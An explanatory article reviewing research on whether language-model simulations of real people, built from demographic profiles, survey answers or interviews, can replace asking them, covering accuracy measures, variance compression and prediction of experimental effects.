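# Can AI simulations of individual people, built from interviews, replace asking them?

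## What is a simulated respondent, and why build one of a particular person?

A simulated respondent is a language model that answers survey questions in the role of a person. Language models are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to continue whatever text they receive, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. A researcher describes a person to the model, adds a question, and records what the model writes as that person's answer. The description can be of a type of person, such as a retired Catholic teacher who votes Democrat, or of a real individual who sat for an interview or filled in a long questionnaire. A *replica* is a language model instructed to answer as one real person, using information that person gave.

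Many papers say "digital twin" or "generative agent" instead. The второй term comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which used it for twenty-five invented characters in a game town who planned their days, gossiped and went to a Valentine's Day party. Those characters only had to be believable, but a replica faces a harder test because its answers can be checked against a real person's.

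Social scientists want such simulations mostly to test ideas before trying them on real people. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes "what if" questions such as how people would react to a new public health message, a product launch or a political shock. A real survey needs fresh respondents each time, but a replica, once built, can answer a new questionnaire whenever a researcher sends one.

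### How a model comes to answer as someone

Researchers usually put all the information about the person in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and leave the model itself unchanged. They have to supply that text again with every new batch of questions. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) prints a typical example. The prompt instructs a small model from Meta to play the following person, then gives the person's gender, age, religion, education and income, among other details. It then adds the order "Do not hedge or speak in generalities", presumably because chatbots, unlike survey respondents, tend to give both sides of a question. If the person has answered earlier questions, the researchers include those answers too.

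The *base model* is the language model underneath a replica. It answers questions even when the researcher tells it nothing about the person, and it relies mostly on these default answers when the description is thin.

The least detailed description in common use is a demographic profile, which gives a person's age, sex, race, education and party. A simulated respondent built only from this profile is a *demographic persona*. A set of simulated respondents, usually personas, that stands in for a sample of people is a *silicon sample*. Researchers can write thousands of personas from census tables without speaking to anyone. But two women of the same age, race, education and party produce the same prompt, so no model, however good, can tell them apart, even if one runs a factory and the other's brother died in one.

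Past survey answers distinguish the two women better. To build a *survey replica*, researchers give a model the survey questions a person has already answered, along with the answers, and the model infers how the person would answer others. For example, someone who distrusts banks, Congress and the press probably distrusts drug companies too. But researchers chose the original questions, which may not cover the person's most important experience.

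An *interview replica* is built from the transcript of a long conversation in which the person talked about family, work, money, illness or politics in their own words. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used interviews of this kind with 1,052 American adults. A *combined replica* is built from both the transcript and the person's survey answers.

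### One person, a population, or an effect

People use simulations for different purposes, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. In an invented example, five residents of a town answer a yes/no question: should the council ban cars from the main street?

| | Real answer | Simulated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | No |
| Boris | Yes | No |
| Carmen | No | Yes |
| Dmitri | No | Yes |
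| Ellen | No | No |
| **Share saying yes** | **40%** | **40%** |

The simulation gives a council the exact figure it needs to predict a vote, but it gets Asha, Boris, Carmen and Dmitri wrong. It gets Ellen right only because five people cannot split evenly. Without her, the remaining four would divide two against two in both columns, and the simulation would match the population share exactly while getting every individual wrong.

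Less obviously, a simulation can predict each person well and still misrepresent the group. Suppose ten people each have a 70% chance of saying yes. The best guess for each person is yes, so a simulation that always makes the best guess will be right for about seven of them, which is as well as anyone could do. But it will report that all ten say yes, when about three say no. This is called *variance compression*, meaning that simulated answers vary less than real ones, and Park and colleagues warn that something like it can happen with their own replicas.

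Pollsters care about the population, and their experience so far is discouraging. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and five co-authors at the Pew Research Center, 2026) found that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that some answers also looked nearly universal. We would expect this if a model tends to give each respondent the most likely answer for someone of that description, though it could have other causes.

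Experimenters want to know the effect of changing the question or the treatment. For example, an experimenter might tell half the town that a lorry hit a child on the main street last year, tell the other half nothing, and compare their support for the ban. If support is 50% among those who heard the story and 40% among the rest, the story raised it by ten points. A simulation that moves from 15% to 25% has the effect right and both levels wrong. One that moves from 40% to 80% has the right starting point and direction, but it exaggerates the effect and would badly mislead a campaign deciding whether to pay for leaflets. This second error occurs in practice. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both people and replicas. The combined replicas did well at showing which experiments had large effects and which had small ones, but they overstated the size of the effects by a median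 factor of 4.9.

### How to score a replica

To test a replica, researchers need answers that the person has given but that weren't used to build the replica. If Carmen answers ten questions, a researcher can put seven of the answers into the prompt and test the replica on the other three, called *held-out questions*. The test fails if information about those answers reaches the model another way, which is called *leakage*. For example, Carmen may have said in the interview that she cycles to work and hates the traffic, in which case answering a question about cars is hardly a prediction. The survey's results may also be public and included in the model's training data.

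A replica can also fail to match a person's answers because the person is inconsistent. *Test-retest agreement* measures how often people repeat their own answers when asked again, usually two weeks later. If Boris answers ten questions twice and gives the same answer to eight, his agreement is 80%. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

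Many studies calculate *normalised accuracy*, which is a replica's accuracy divided by the person's test-retest agreement. A replica that matches six of Boris's ten first answers has an accuracy of 60%. Boris's test-retest agreement is 80%, so the replica's normalised accuracy is 60/80, or 75%. The two figures are easy to confuse. The Stanford HAI brief reports, for an earlier version of the interview study, that replicas matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own. Since people matched roughly 80% of their own answers, the replicas matched about 68%.

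A replica can score higher than a person's test-retest agreement. Suppose Dmitri wavers on a question and says yes 80% of the time. The chance that two of his answers agree is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A replica that always says yes will match him 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 80/68, or 118%. A replica that scores near 100% therefore predicts a person's answers about as well as their own earlier answers would, but there may still be room to predict them better.

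Accuracy of either sort can also be high because most people give the same answer. If nine people in ten trust their doctor, a simulation that answers yes for everybody scores 90% but can't identify the tenth person. *Correlation across people* reveals this problem by measuring, for one question, how well the replicas' answers track which people answer higher or lower than others. It runs from 1 (perfect tracking) through 0 (none) to −1 (the order reversed). Say the five residents rate their trust in the police from 1 to 10 and answer 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, while their replicas answer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The correlation is 1, because each two-point rise among the residents goes with a one-point rise among the replicas. But only one of the five replicas' answers is exactly right, and their answers spread half as widely as the real ones. The correlation matters for ranking the residents, the exact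 match for quoting one of them, and the spread for describing the town.

### Why AI developers have a use for them

AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave, and these have to cover situations that nobody wrote down in advance. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need such values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Somebody still has to decide what good judgment would be, and worked examples may not settle it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about the difficult cases, of which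 there are a great many. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 generated scenarios that each force a choice between values, and the answers that twelve leading models gave. The researchers found principles that contradict each other and wording that models read in different ways. Where the models disagreed most, they also broke the specifications 5 to 13 times as often. Asking a hundred people about every scenario, at a minute each, would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. OpenAI does ask the public where they disagree with the new Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and developers have run more organised public-input exercises, but no such exercise could cover that many scenarios.

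Much of the work around these judgments needs fewer and fewer people. Researchers can generate test scenarios by the hundred thousand, and some are automating the revision of specifications. In Park and colleagues' study, an AI interviewer held the conversations, and AI agents later extended the analysis code, checked figures against the data and drafted text under human oversight. Collecting people's verdicts on what a model ought to do remains one of the slow steps. A replica that could give its person's verdict on each new case within minutes would make that step much faster. It is less clear whether replicas would serve the purpose of asking the public. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) refers to AI that more people can "help shape", and it is not obvious that a woman has helped shape anything if her replica answered a thousand questions overnight.

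### An illustration: the falsified safety record

A *model-behaviour question* asks what an AI system should do in a given situation. Here is an invented one, purely as an illustration.

> A maintenance worker at a chemical plant uses an AI assistant for email and paperwork. The assistant learns from the worker's messages that a valve test that was never done will go into the plant's safety record as passed. The worker now asks for help with the record. Should the assistant **refuse** to help and do nothing more, **warn** the worker that the false entry could get people hurt and then do as the worker decides, or **report** the plan to the plant's safety officer without asking the worker?

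A developer might want to know how the public divides among the three answers, or how many people would change their answer if the report went to the police instead of the safety officer. Or the developer might want to know how one particular person would answer, someone who knows plants like this one and has no time for a questionnaire.

A demographic profile is of little help here. Past survey answers might help more, by showing how far someone trusts large companies. An interview might reveal that the person once lost their job for complaining about a faulty machine. Interview replicas seem designed to use this kind of fact, but it still doesn't make the person's answer clear. Someone with that history might want the assistant to report, because nobody listened last time. The same person might be appalled at software that informs on workers to their employer. The model has to give one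 answer, and only the person can confirm that it is correct.

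## What did the earlier studies with demographic profiles find?

Large election surveys record both who the respondents are and how they voted, which made them an obvious place to test simulated respondents. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote first-person backstories for participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. Each backstory covered up to ten facts, including race, age, sex, church attendance, ideology and party. They gave the backstories to GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and had it complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...". They called the result a silicon sample, a name that is still used.

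Most people at the time discussed bias in language models as a single lean. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had many leans, because it had learned from many kinds of people, and that a backstory selects one of them. Their term *algorithmic fidelity* means how closely the relations between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model match those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it:

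1. Readers cannot tell the generated answers from human ones.
2. Readers can infer the respondent's background from the answers.
3. The answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
4. Demographics, ideas and behaviour go together in the generated data as they do in human data.

They set no pass marks, and asked for repeated evidence across topics and groups instead.

The method also addresses the objection that people who write on the internet are not typical of the country. The Republican share of the vote is the sum, over all backstories *b*, of P(Republican | *b*) × P(*b*), where P(*b*) is how common that backstory is. A model on its own would get P(*b*) wrong, so Argyle and colleagues took it from the survey. GPT-3 only had to supply P(Republican | *b*), the probability that someone with that backstory votes Republican.

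### How well GPT-3 matched the votes

GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, against 40.4% among the real respondents. For Donald Trump it gave 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have read the 2020 result. Argyle and colleagues also compared each respondent's vote with GPT-3's completion:

| Votes that GPT-3 matched | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
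|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents leaning to neither party | 59% | 62% | 53% |

The top row is less impressive than it looks, because the backstory included the person's party. Someone who calls themselves a strong Republican nearly always votes Republican, so a one-line rule based on party, with no language model, would presumably match those votes about as well. For independents, whose party identification doesn't indicate how they will vote, GPT-3 did little better than a coin toss in 2020. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. That is fair, but these are also the voters about whom a pollster could learn something new from a simulation.

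Two further tests did not depend on votes. In one, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters. Given the backstory of a young, upper-class, strongly Republican white man, it described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. The researchers then paid 2,873 people to judge a mixture of human lists and GPT-3's. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, so they could not tell the two apart. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, compared with 33% by chance.

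In the other test, GPT-3 predicted a respondent's answer to one question from their answers to eleven others. Argyle and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of answers was linked, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the human and the simulated data. On average, the strength of a link differed by 0.026 between the two datasets. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this average, but pairs with stronger links in the human data mostly had stronger links in the simulated data too.

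Argyle and colleagues did not claim that GPT-3 could simulate a specific individual. They recommended silicon samples for trying out questions and hypotheses before paying for real respondents, and noted that the word lists had cost them $29. Others have claimed more. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, an October 2026 blog post for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) referred to several fashionable start-ups and hundreds of research papers on the subject.

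### Good averages and bad relationships

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) used a finer measure than a choice between two candidates, the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a social group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They had ChatGPT 3.5 play each of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020 thirty times, and collected about 3.6 million ratings of groups such as Muslims, conservatives and the two parties.

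ChatGPT put the groups in roughly the right order, and each of its averages fell within one standard deviation of the human average. Standard deviation measures how widely answers spread, and people disagree a lot on these questions, so this is a lenient test. But the simulated answers varied much less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups. The personas were also too partisan. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, in some cases by 10 or 20 points.

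These two errors would spoil even the modest use that Argyle and colleagues had in mind. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Americans have become more hostile to the other party since 2012, and uses a silicon sample to decide how many people to recruit. The number needed grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the change. In the real data, the change was 7.8 points with a standard deviation of 31.4, while ChatGPT gave 12.5 and 16.1. An 80% chance of detecting the change would require 129 people based on the real figures but only 16 based on ChatGPT's, so a researcher who trusted the simulation would recruit far too few people to detect the change reliably.

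Social scientists mostly want to know which people hold which feelings. For example, do older people feel colder towards immigrants than younger people of the same party, education and income? A regression measures this with a coefficient, which in this case is the change in rating associated with age when the other traits stay fixed. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the human and the simulated ratings, and 48% of the coefficients differed by more than chance would explain. In 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all comparisons, the simulated coefficient had the opposite sign from the human one.

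This seems to be because ChatGPT was relying on the political facts in the prompt. When Bisbee and colleagues removed them, the errors grew sharply in ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. When they kept the political facts and removed age, race, sex, education and income, the errors hardly changed. So the demographic details contributed very little, at least to the accuracy of these ratings.

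Writing the prompt as "I am" instead of "You are" also made the personas less polarised but less accurate overall. Bisbee and colleagues ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model between the last two runs. The June ratings were close to April's, but a rating of 10 in April corresponded on average to about 26 in July, so some of the dislike had disappeared without any change in public opinion. OpenAI kept the older version available only until September 2023, after which nobody could repeat the original study exactly.

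ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, but some of these problems remain in newer models. Smith reports that the synthetic respondents in Pew's 2026 tests still exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

### Does the model respond to the question at all?

A multiple-choice answer can also depend on how the researcher lays out the options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey to 43 models, without giving them any persona. They measured the probability each model assigned to writing "A", "B" and so on next, and repeated each question with the options in every order, or in a large sample of orders.

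If the researcher shuffles the answer options, a model that responds only to their meaning should choose each letter equally often. With two options, it should choose "A" 50% of the time, so a model that chooses "A" 80% of the time has an "A-bias" of 30 percentage points. All 43 models had a substantial bias of this kind, and the smaller ones often chose "A" almost regardless of the question.

Averaging over the orders removes the bias. After averaging, the models that had learned only to continue text gave nearly equal probability to every option on every question. For example, most people answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past twelve months, but these models gave yes and no nearly equal probability. Models with further training to follow instructions varied more from question to question but were not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its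 answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

This affects how to interpret claims that a model "represents" some group. If a model's answers are close to an even split, the group whose answers are most evenly split will look best represented, whatever the model learned about that group. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion polls as well as the census, and think it explains part of an earlier finding by Santurkar and others about whose opinions language models reflect.

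The even split is compatible with Bisbee and colleagues' finding that simulated answers varied too little, because the two teams did different things. The census prompts included nothing about the respondent that would favor one answer to a question about their sex or health insurance. Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT a profile, such as that of a strong Democrat, so it could draw on a stereotype. The census result is therefore weak evidence against personas and even weaker evidence against replicas, but it is good evidence that researchers should shuffle the options before they believe any answer. The largest models in the census study were the best of the 43 tested, but they are now well behind current models.

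### Predicting the results of experiments

Silicon samples have done best at predicting the results of experiments. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had registered every experiment in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. The team had GPT-4 play a varied sample of Americans, showed these personas the messages the real participants had read, and compared the average answers under each condition.

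The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects. GPT-4's training data might have included accounts of the experiments, but the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the time that data ended. On a second set of studies, 15 "megastudies" that each test many treatments at once, the correlation was lower but still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts.

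GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. Bickley, an economist who wrote a commentary on the study, reports that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every prediction would not change the correlation. A health department with ten draft messages could reasonably use such a simulation to choose which three to test, but not to estimate how many more people would get vaccinated. Bickley also notes that the model's forecasts combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone.

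Other teams have extended the result. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models further on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). The best model's answer distributions were 36% closer to people's on studies outside its training data. Recht reports that, in late October 2026, the economist Eva Vivalt published work in which language models predicted the outcomes of newly published economic trials with surprising accuracy.

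Moral subjects may be harder to predict. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) correctly predicted the outcomes of about 78% of 276 experiments in real-world settings, but did worse on those about ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. Whether an AI assistant should report its user is clearly a question of this kind.

### Why an average is easier to predict than a person

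A simulation can predict the result of an experiment on thousands of people and still be poor at predicting any one of them. Suppose, in an invented experiment, that a message raises average support for a policy from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale, and that individual answers have a standard deviation of 25. A model given both averages and no other information would predict the effect exactly. But its best prediction for each person who read the message would be 55, which would typically be wrong by about 25 points.

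The real experiment avoids this problem because individual differences average out. With 1,000 people in each group, the uncertainty in each average is 25 divided by the square root of 1,000, or about 0.8 points. So to predict an experiment's result, a model only needs information about which kinds of message persuade people. People have written a great deal about that, but very little about why one particular retired teacher gave the policy a 20.

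A model may be able to predict a study's results without playing the participants. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, tested how well two models could forecast the effects in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. These forecasts don't show that either GPT-4 or the experts could have filled in a participant's questionnaire.

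Recht describes the disagreement over silicon samples as one between prediction and measurement. He considers language models excellent at prediction, but he worries that they can match the answers of a category of people while showing no diversity within it, as if all computer science professors in their forties who write a blog gave the same response. He leaves open whether the fault lies with the model or with researchers who describe people as combinations of categories.

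Thin descriptions may also help explain the exaggerated effects. In a real experiment, chance decides who reads which message, so the two groups contain the same mix of people. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the groups in a simulated experiment may differ, because the model uses the message as a clue when it fills in whatever the profile leaves out. For example, given the profile of a thirty-year-old man, the model may simulate a serious athlete if a health coach talks to him in technical terms, but someone who rarely exercises if the coach speaks generally.

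The town considering a car ban shows how much this could matter. Suppose a profile fits parents and non-parents equally well, and that 60% of parents and 20% of non-parents support the ban, so average support is 40%. Suppose also that the story about the injured child actually raises support by ten points in both groups, to an average of 50%. A model given the story might assign an 80% probability to the resident being a parent. Simulated support would then be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30, or 62%, and the effect would look like 22 points instead of 10.

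Lin and colleagues tested for such drift by asking the simulated people about things the treatment could not have changed, such as their race. The answers shifted between conditions in several model families. Drift can shrink or inflate an effect, and nobody has shown that it accounts for the doubling Bickley describes. Adding facts about the person helped when they were relevant to the experiment, but less relevant facts helped inconsistently and sometimes made the bias worse. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues' combined replicas still overstated effects despite having a great many facts to work from.

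### Consistent with itself, but not with people

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested whether a simulation can be trusted if it gives nearly the same results every time. Their study, summarised in *Consistently Wrong* on their research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), used a 123-variable survey about plant-based meat. They ran it in three weekly waves, with human samples from the online panel Prolific and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini.

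They generated the respondents in three ways and counted how often the results passed a test of consistency from wave to wave. When one prompt produced a batch of respondents, the pass rate was 0.59. Building respondents one after another raised it to 0.75. The best method, which first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, reached 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for the human samples.

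Agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the better methods improved it much less. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, but opinions of particular products and the relationships between variables were less stable. The survey differs from the election studies in two ways that probably hurt the simulations. No trait predicts someone's opinion of a soya burger as well as party predicts their vote, and the models invented the personas, whereas Argyle and Bisbee copied theirs from real respondents. A company that buys a synthetic survey may well get invented personas too, and it will learn very little about its customers by ordering the same survey twice to check the results.

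### What a better model cannot fix

Some of these faults belong to particular models and may fade, but the limit set by identical profiles will remain. If people who share a profile split 60 to 40 on a question, a model given only the profile can be right about at most 60% of them. This limit may partly explain GPT-3's trouble with independents in 2020.

Getting past that limit takes more information about each person. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts built on longer life stories reproduced a population's variation more accurately than short profiles did. But life stories from real people take a lot of work to collect. Argyle and colleagues paid $29 for their word lists, whereas Park and colleagues needed about two hours of conversation with every participant.

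## How closely do interview replicas match the people they copy?

Park and colleagues paid each of their 1,052 participants $60 for a two-hour interview and a first round of questionnaires and games. The AI interviewer followed a script that sociologists had written for another study, the American Voices Project. The script began with "tell me the story of your life", covered family, police, health, debts, race and politics, and ended with what the person valued most. The interviewer improvised about 80 follow-up questions per person. Nobody wrote the script with the later questionnaires in mind, which makes good results more convincing.

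The replicas are simple. In the current version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 receives the whole interview transcript, up to four questions, and an instruction to answer "exactly as this person would". The researchers then compare its answers with the person's own. Two weeks after the first round, the participants answered everything again except the interview.

### Accuracy on the General Social Survey

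The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, on subjects from gun permits to job satisfaction. A replica scored a point only if it picked the exact option the person had picked.

| Source of the answers | Answers matched | Distance covered from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | – |
| The sample's commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic persona | 60.4% | 5% |
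| Survey replica | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview replica | 69.4% | 50% |
| Combined replica | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned open model | 75.2% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column is calculated from Park and colleagues' figures and is not their own measure. Someone who knows nothing about the individuals can match 59.3% of the answers by always choosing the most popular option. The people themselves match 79.5%. The interview replicas cover 10.1 points of this 20.2-point gap, and the combined replicas cover 13.5. The demographic persona covers about one point, so knowing someone's age, sex, race, ideology and party improved very little here on choosing the most popular answer.

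The fine-tuned model is Qwen3.5-27B, which anyone can download. The researchers trained it further on other participants' answers to the same questions, which the replicas did not have. They also used those answers to train a standard statistical method with no language model, which made predictions from people's other survey answers and their demographics. This method reached 72.6% after training on about 840 participants' answers to each question, and 69.8% after training on 200. So a researcher who can ask 200 of these people a new question could predict the others' answers about as well as the interview replicas do. The reason to build the replicas is that they need no answers to the new question.

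People who dropped out were harder to predict. Park and colleagues built combined replicas for 415 participants who finished the first round but not the second. These matched 68.3% of answers, compared with 72.8% in the main sample. Perhaps people who complete both rounds of a long study also answer more carefully. Either way, the main figures come from fairly cooperative participants.

### What the famous 85% measured

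Park and colleagues published the first version of the study in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The replicas, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. Participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when asked again, so the replicas' normalised accuracy was 0.85 (68.85 divided by 81.25).

The number has lasted. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites it, two years and several models later. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, cite an intermediate version of the study, with 0.83 for interview replicas and 0.86 for combined ones. On the current figures an interview replica scores 69.4/79.5, or 0.87. (The researchers' own table has 0.88, because they work out the ratio for each person and then average.)

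Always guessing the most common answer, which requires knowing nothing about the individual, gives a normalised accuracy of 0.75 (59.3/79.5), and random guessing gives 0.44. The interview therefore raised the score from 0.75 to 0.87, which is a real improvement but a much smaller one than "87% as good as asking again" suggests. Park and colleagues preregistered normalised accuracy as a metric, but they now report raw accuracy beside the retest figure and leave the normalised values to the supplement. This is clearer, since a reader can compare raw accuracy with the accuracy of simple guessing.

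"Half the distance" is a rough figure, because the retest is also an imperfect benchmark. When the researchers ran the interview replicas twice, Claude gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the participants, and a predictor that consistent can in principle score above the retest. But on 108 of the 131 questions that allow a comparison, the participants were more consistent over two weeks than earlier estimates of the survey's reliability would predict. Some of them may have remembered their first answers, which would make the retest harder to match.

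### What the interview contributes

Interview and survey replicas have almost identical overall scores, but they are good at different things. Park and colleagues sorted the 150 questions by theme:

| Theme (number of questions) | Demographic persona | Survey replica | Interview replica | Combined replica | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour (35) | 65% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 85% |
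| Self-descriptions, such as happiness and class (18) | 45% | 62% | 66% | 68% | 76% |
| Political attitudes and votes (67) | 62% | 69% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61% | 68% | 65% | 69% | 79% |

The first two rows cover about a third of the questions but, by a simple weighting, account for about two thirds of the interview replicas' lead over demographic personas. The lead is only four points in the bottom row, social and moral attitudes, where the replicas also fall furthest short of the retest. That row is probably the study's best guide to how well replicas would match people's views on whether an AI assistant should report its user, since such a view is much more like a moral attitude than a fact about someone's job.

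What participants said in their interviews explains some of this pattern. Park and colleagues had Claude read 200 transcripts and mark which survey answers they contained. On average, participants stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions outright, and stated or implied it for 41%. One implied answer came from a participant who mentioned being on disability benefits for about 17 years, and so presumably had no supervisor at work. For social and moral attitudes, the figures were only 1% and 24%. A model can still guess that someone who calls themselves very liberal opposes the death penalty, but that guess is based on what liberals usually think.

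The researchers tried to prevent the replicas from scoring points by simply repeating answers from the interview. They compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 survey questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words, such as whether the person was married. With those questions included, the interview replicas would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

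The replicas were also nearly as accurate with less material. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview's questions and answers, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This doesn't quite show that a 24-minute interview would do as well, because a random fifth of a long interview still touches on many topics. When the researchers replaced the full transcript with a bullet-point summary, accuracy fell to 68.7%, so most of the benefit comes from what people said rather than how they said it.

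In 2024 the researchers concluded that interviews were more informative than surveys. The two tie in the current version, partly because survey replicas are now given the answers to questions closely related to the one they are predicting. For example, a replica predicting whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong is given that person's answer to the same question about people aged 14 to 16. In an exploratory test with GPT-4o on 100 participants, the survey replicas scored 64.3% under this rule, about level with the interview replicas' 64.0%. Their score fell to 60.2% when the researchers hid the whole block of related questions. Interviews therefore seem more useful than surveys for predicting answers on subjects the survey didn't cover.

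### Personality

The participants also completed a 44-item personality questionnaire, which scores each of the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from 1 to 5. The demographic personas' trait scores were off by 0.65 points on average, which is no better than giving everyone the sample's mean. The interview replicas were off by 0.57, the survey replicas by 0.49 and the combined replicas by 0.47. People's own scores changed by 0.30 between the two rounds.

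The correlations across the five trait scores within each person look better, at 0.83 for interview replicas and 0.86 for combined ones, against 0.95 for the retest. They measure how well a replica reproduces which of someone's traits are high and which are low. If most people rate themselves more agreeable than neurotic, a simulation gets part of that pattern right without any information about the individual. Even the demographic personas reached 0.73. The correlation across people was only 0.56 for interview replicas, against 0.86 for the retest.

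### Games with real money

The participants then played five economic games for a bonus that depended on their choices. In the dictator game, a player receives $5 and decides how much of it to give to another participant. The trust game counts as two games, one for each role. The first player decides how much of $3 to send to a partner, the researchers triple that amount, and the partner decides how much to send back. In the public goods game, four players each choose how much of $4 to put in a common pot, which the researchers double and share out equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do well if they cooperate, but each can earn more by defecting.

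The replicas failed to reproduce individuals' choices here. With every choice on a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the sample's mean for everyone produces an average error of 0.28. The demographic personas and all the replicas had errors between 0.27 and 0.29, so the two-hour interviews brought no improvement over the mean. The people's own choices differed by 0.21 between rounds. The fine-tuned model had an error of 0.24, but only because it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

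Guessing the most common answer for everyone can be more accurate than guessing the mean. In the prisoner's dilemma, 64% of people cooperated. Guessing 0.64 for each person gives an average error of 0.46, but guessing "cooperate" gives 0.36, because it is exactly right for most people. The mean is therefore easy to beat, and failing to beat it is a worse result than it first appears.

Park and colleagues also checked, within each game, whether more generous people had more generous replicas, and found only a slight tendency. The correlation across people averaged 0.11 for both interview and combined replicas, compared with 0.04 for demographic personas and 0.44 for the retest.

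One explanation is that people's stated values are a poor guide to what they do. Someone can talk sincerely about helping others and still keep the five dollars. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. None of the interviewees said how they would play these games, and Claude found a basis in the transcripts for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

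But the base model causes at least part of the error. Given no information about the player, Claude sent 50% of its money in the trust game and put 50% in the common pot. Real people sent 68% and contributed 74%. The combined replicas sent 52% and contributed 56%, close to Claude's default. If the only problem were too little information about conduct in the transcripts, we might expect large errors about individuals but roughly correct averages, whereas the replicas' averages were too low.

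The failure matters less for questions about model behaviour than for economics, because a developer who asks what an assistant should do wants a judgment, and people express judgments in interviews. It would still be unwise to infer conduct from a replica's answer. A replica's answer that the assistant should report the false safety record is weak evidence that the person it copies would keep using an assistant that reported them, or would report a colleague.

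### Eight distortions

The current version of the study also measures how the replicas misrepresent the participants as a group. Park and colleagues took eight known distortions from earlier research and compared demographic personas with combined replicas on each. The first six come from the General Social Survey:

- *Mean bias*: how far the average answer to a question is from the real average, in standard deviations.
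- *Variance compression*: the spread of the simulated answers as a fraction of the real spread.
- *Distributional distance*: how many steps along the answer scale the simulated answers would have to move, on average, to reproduce the real distribution.
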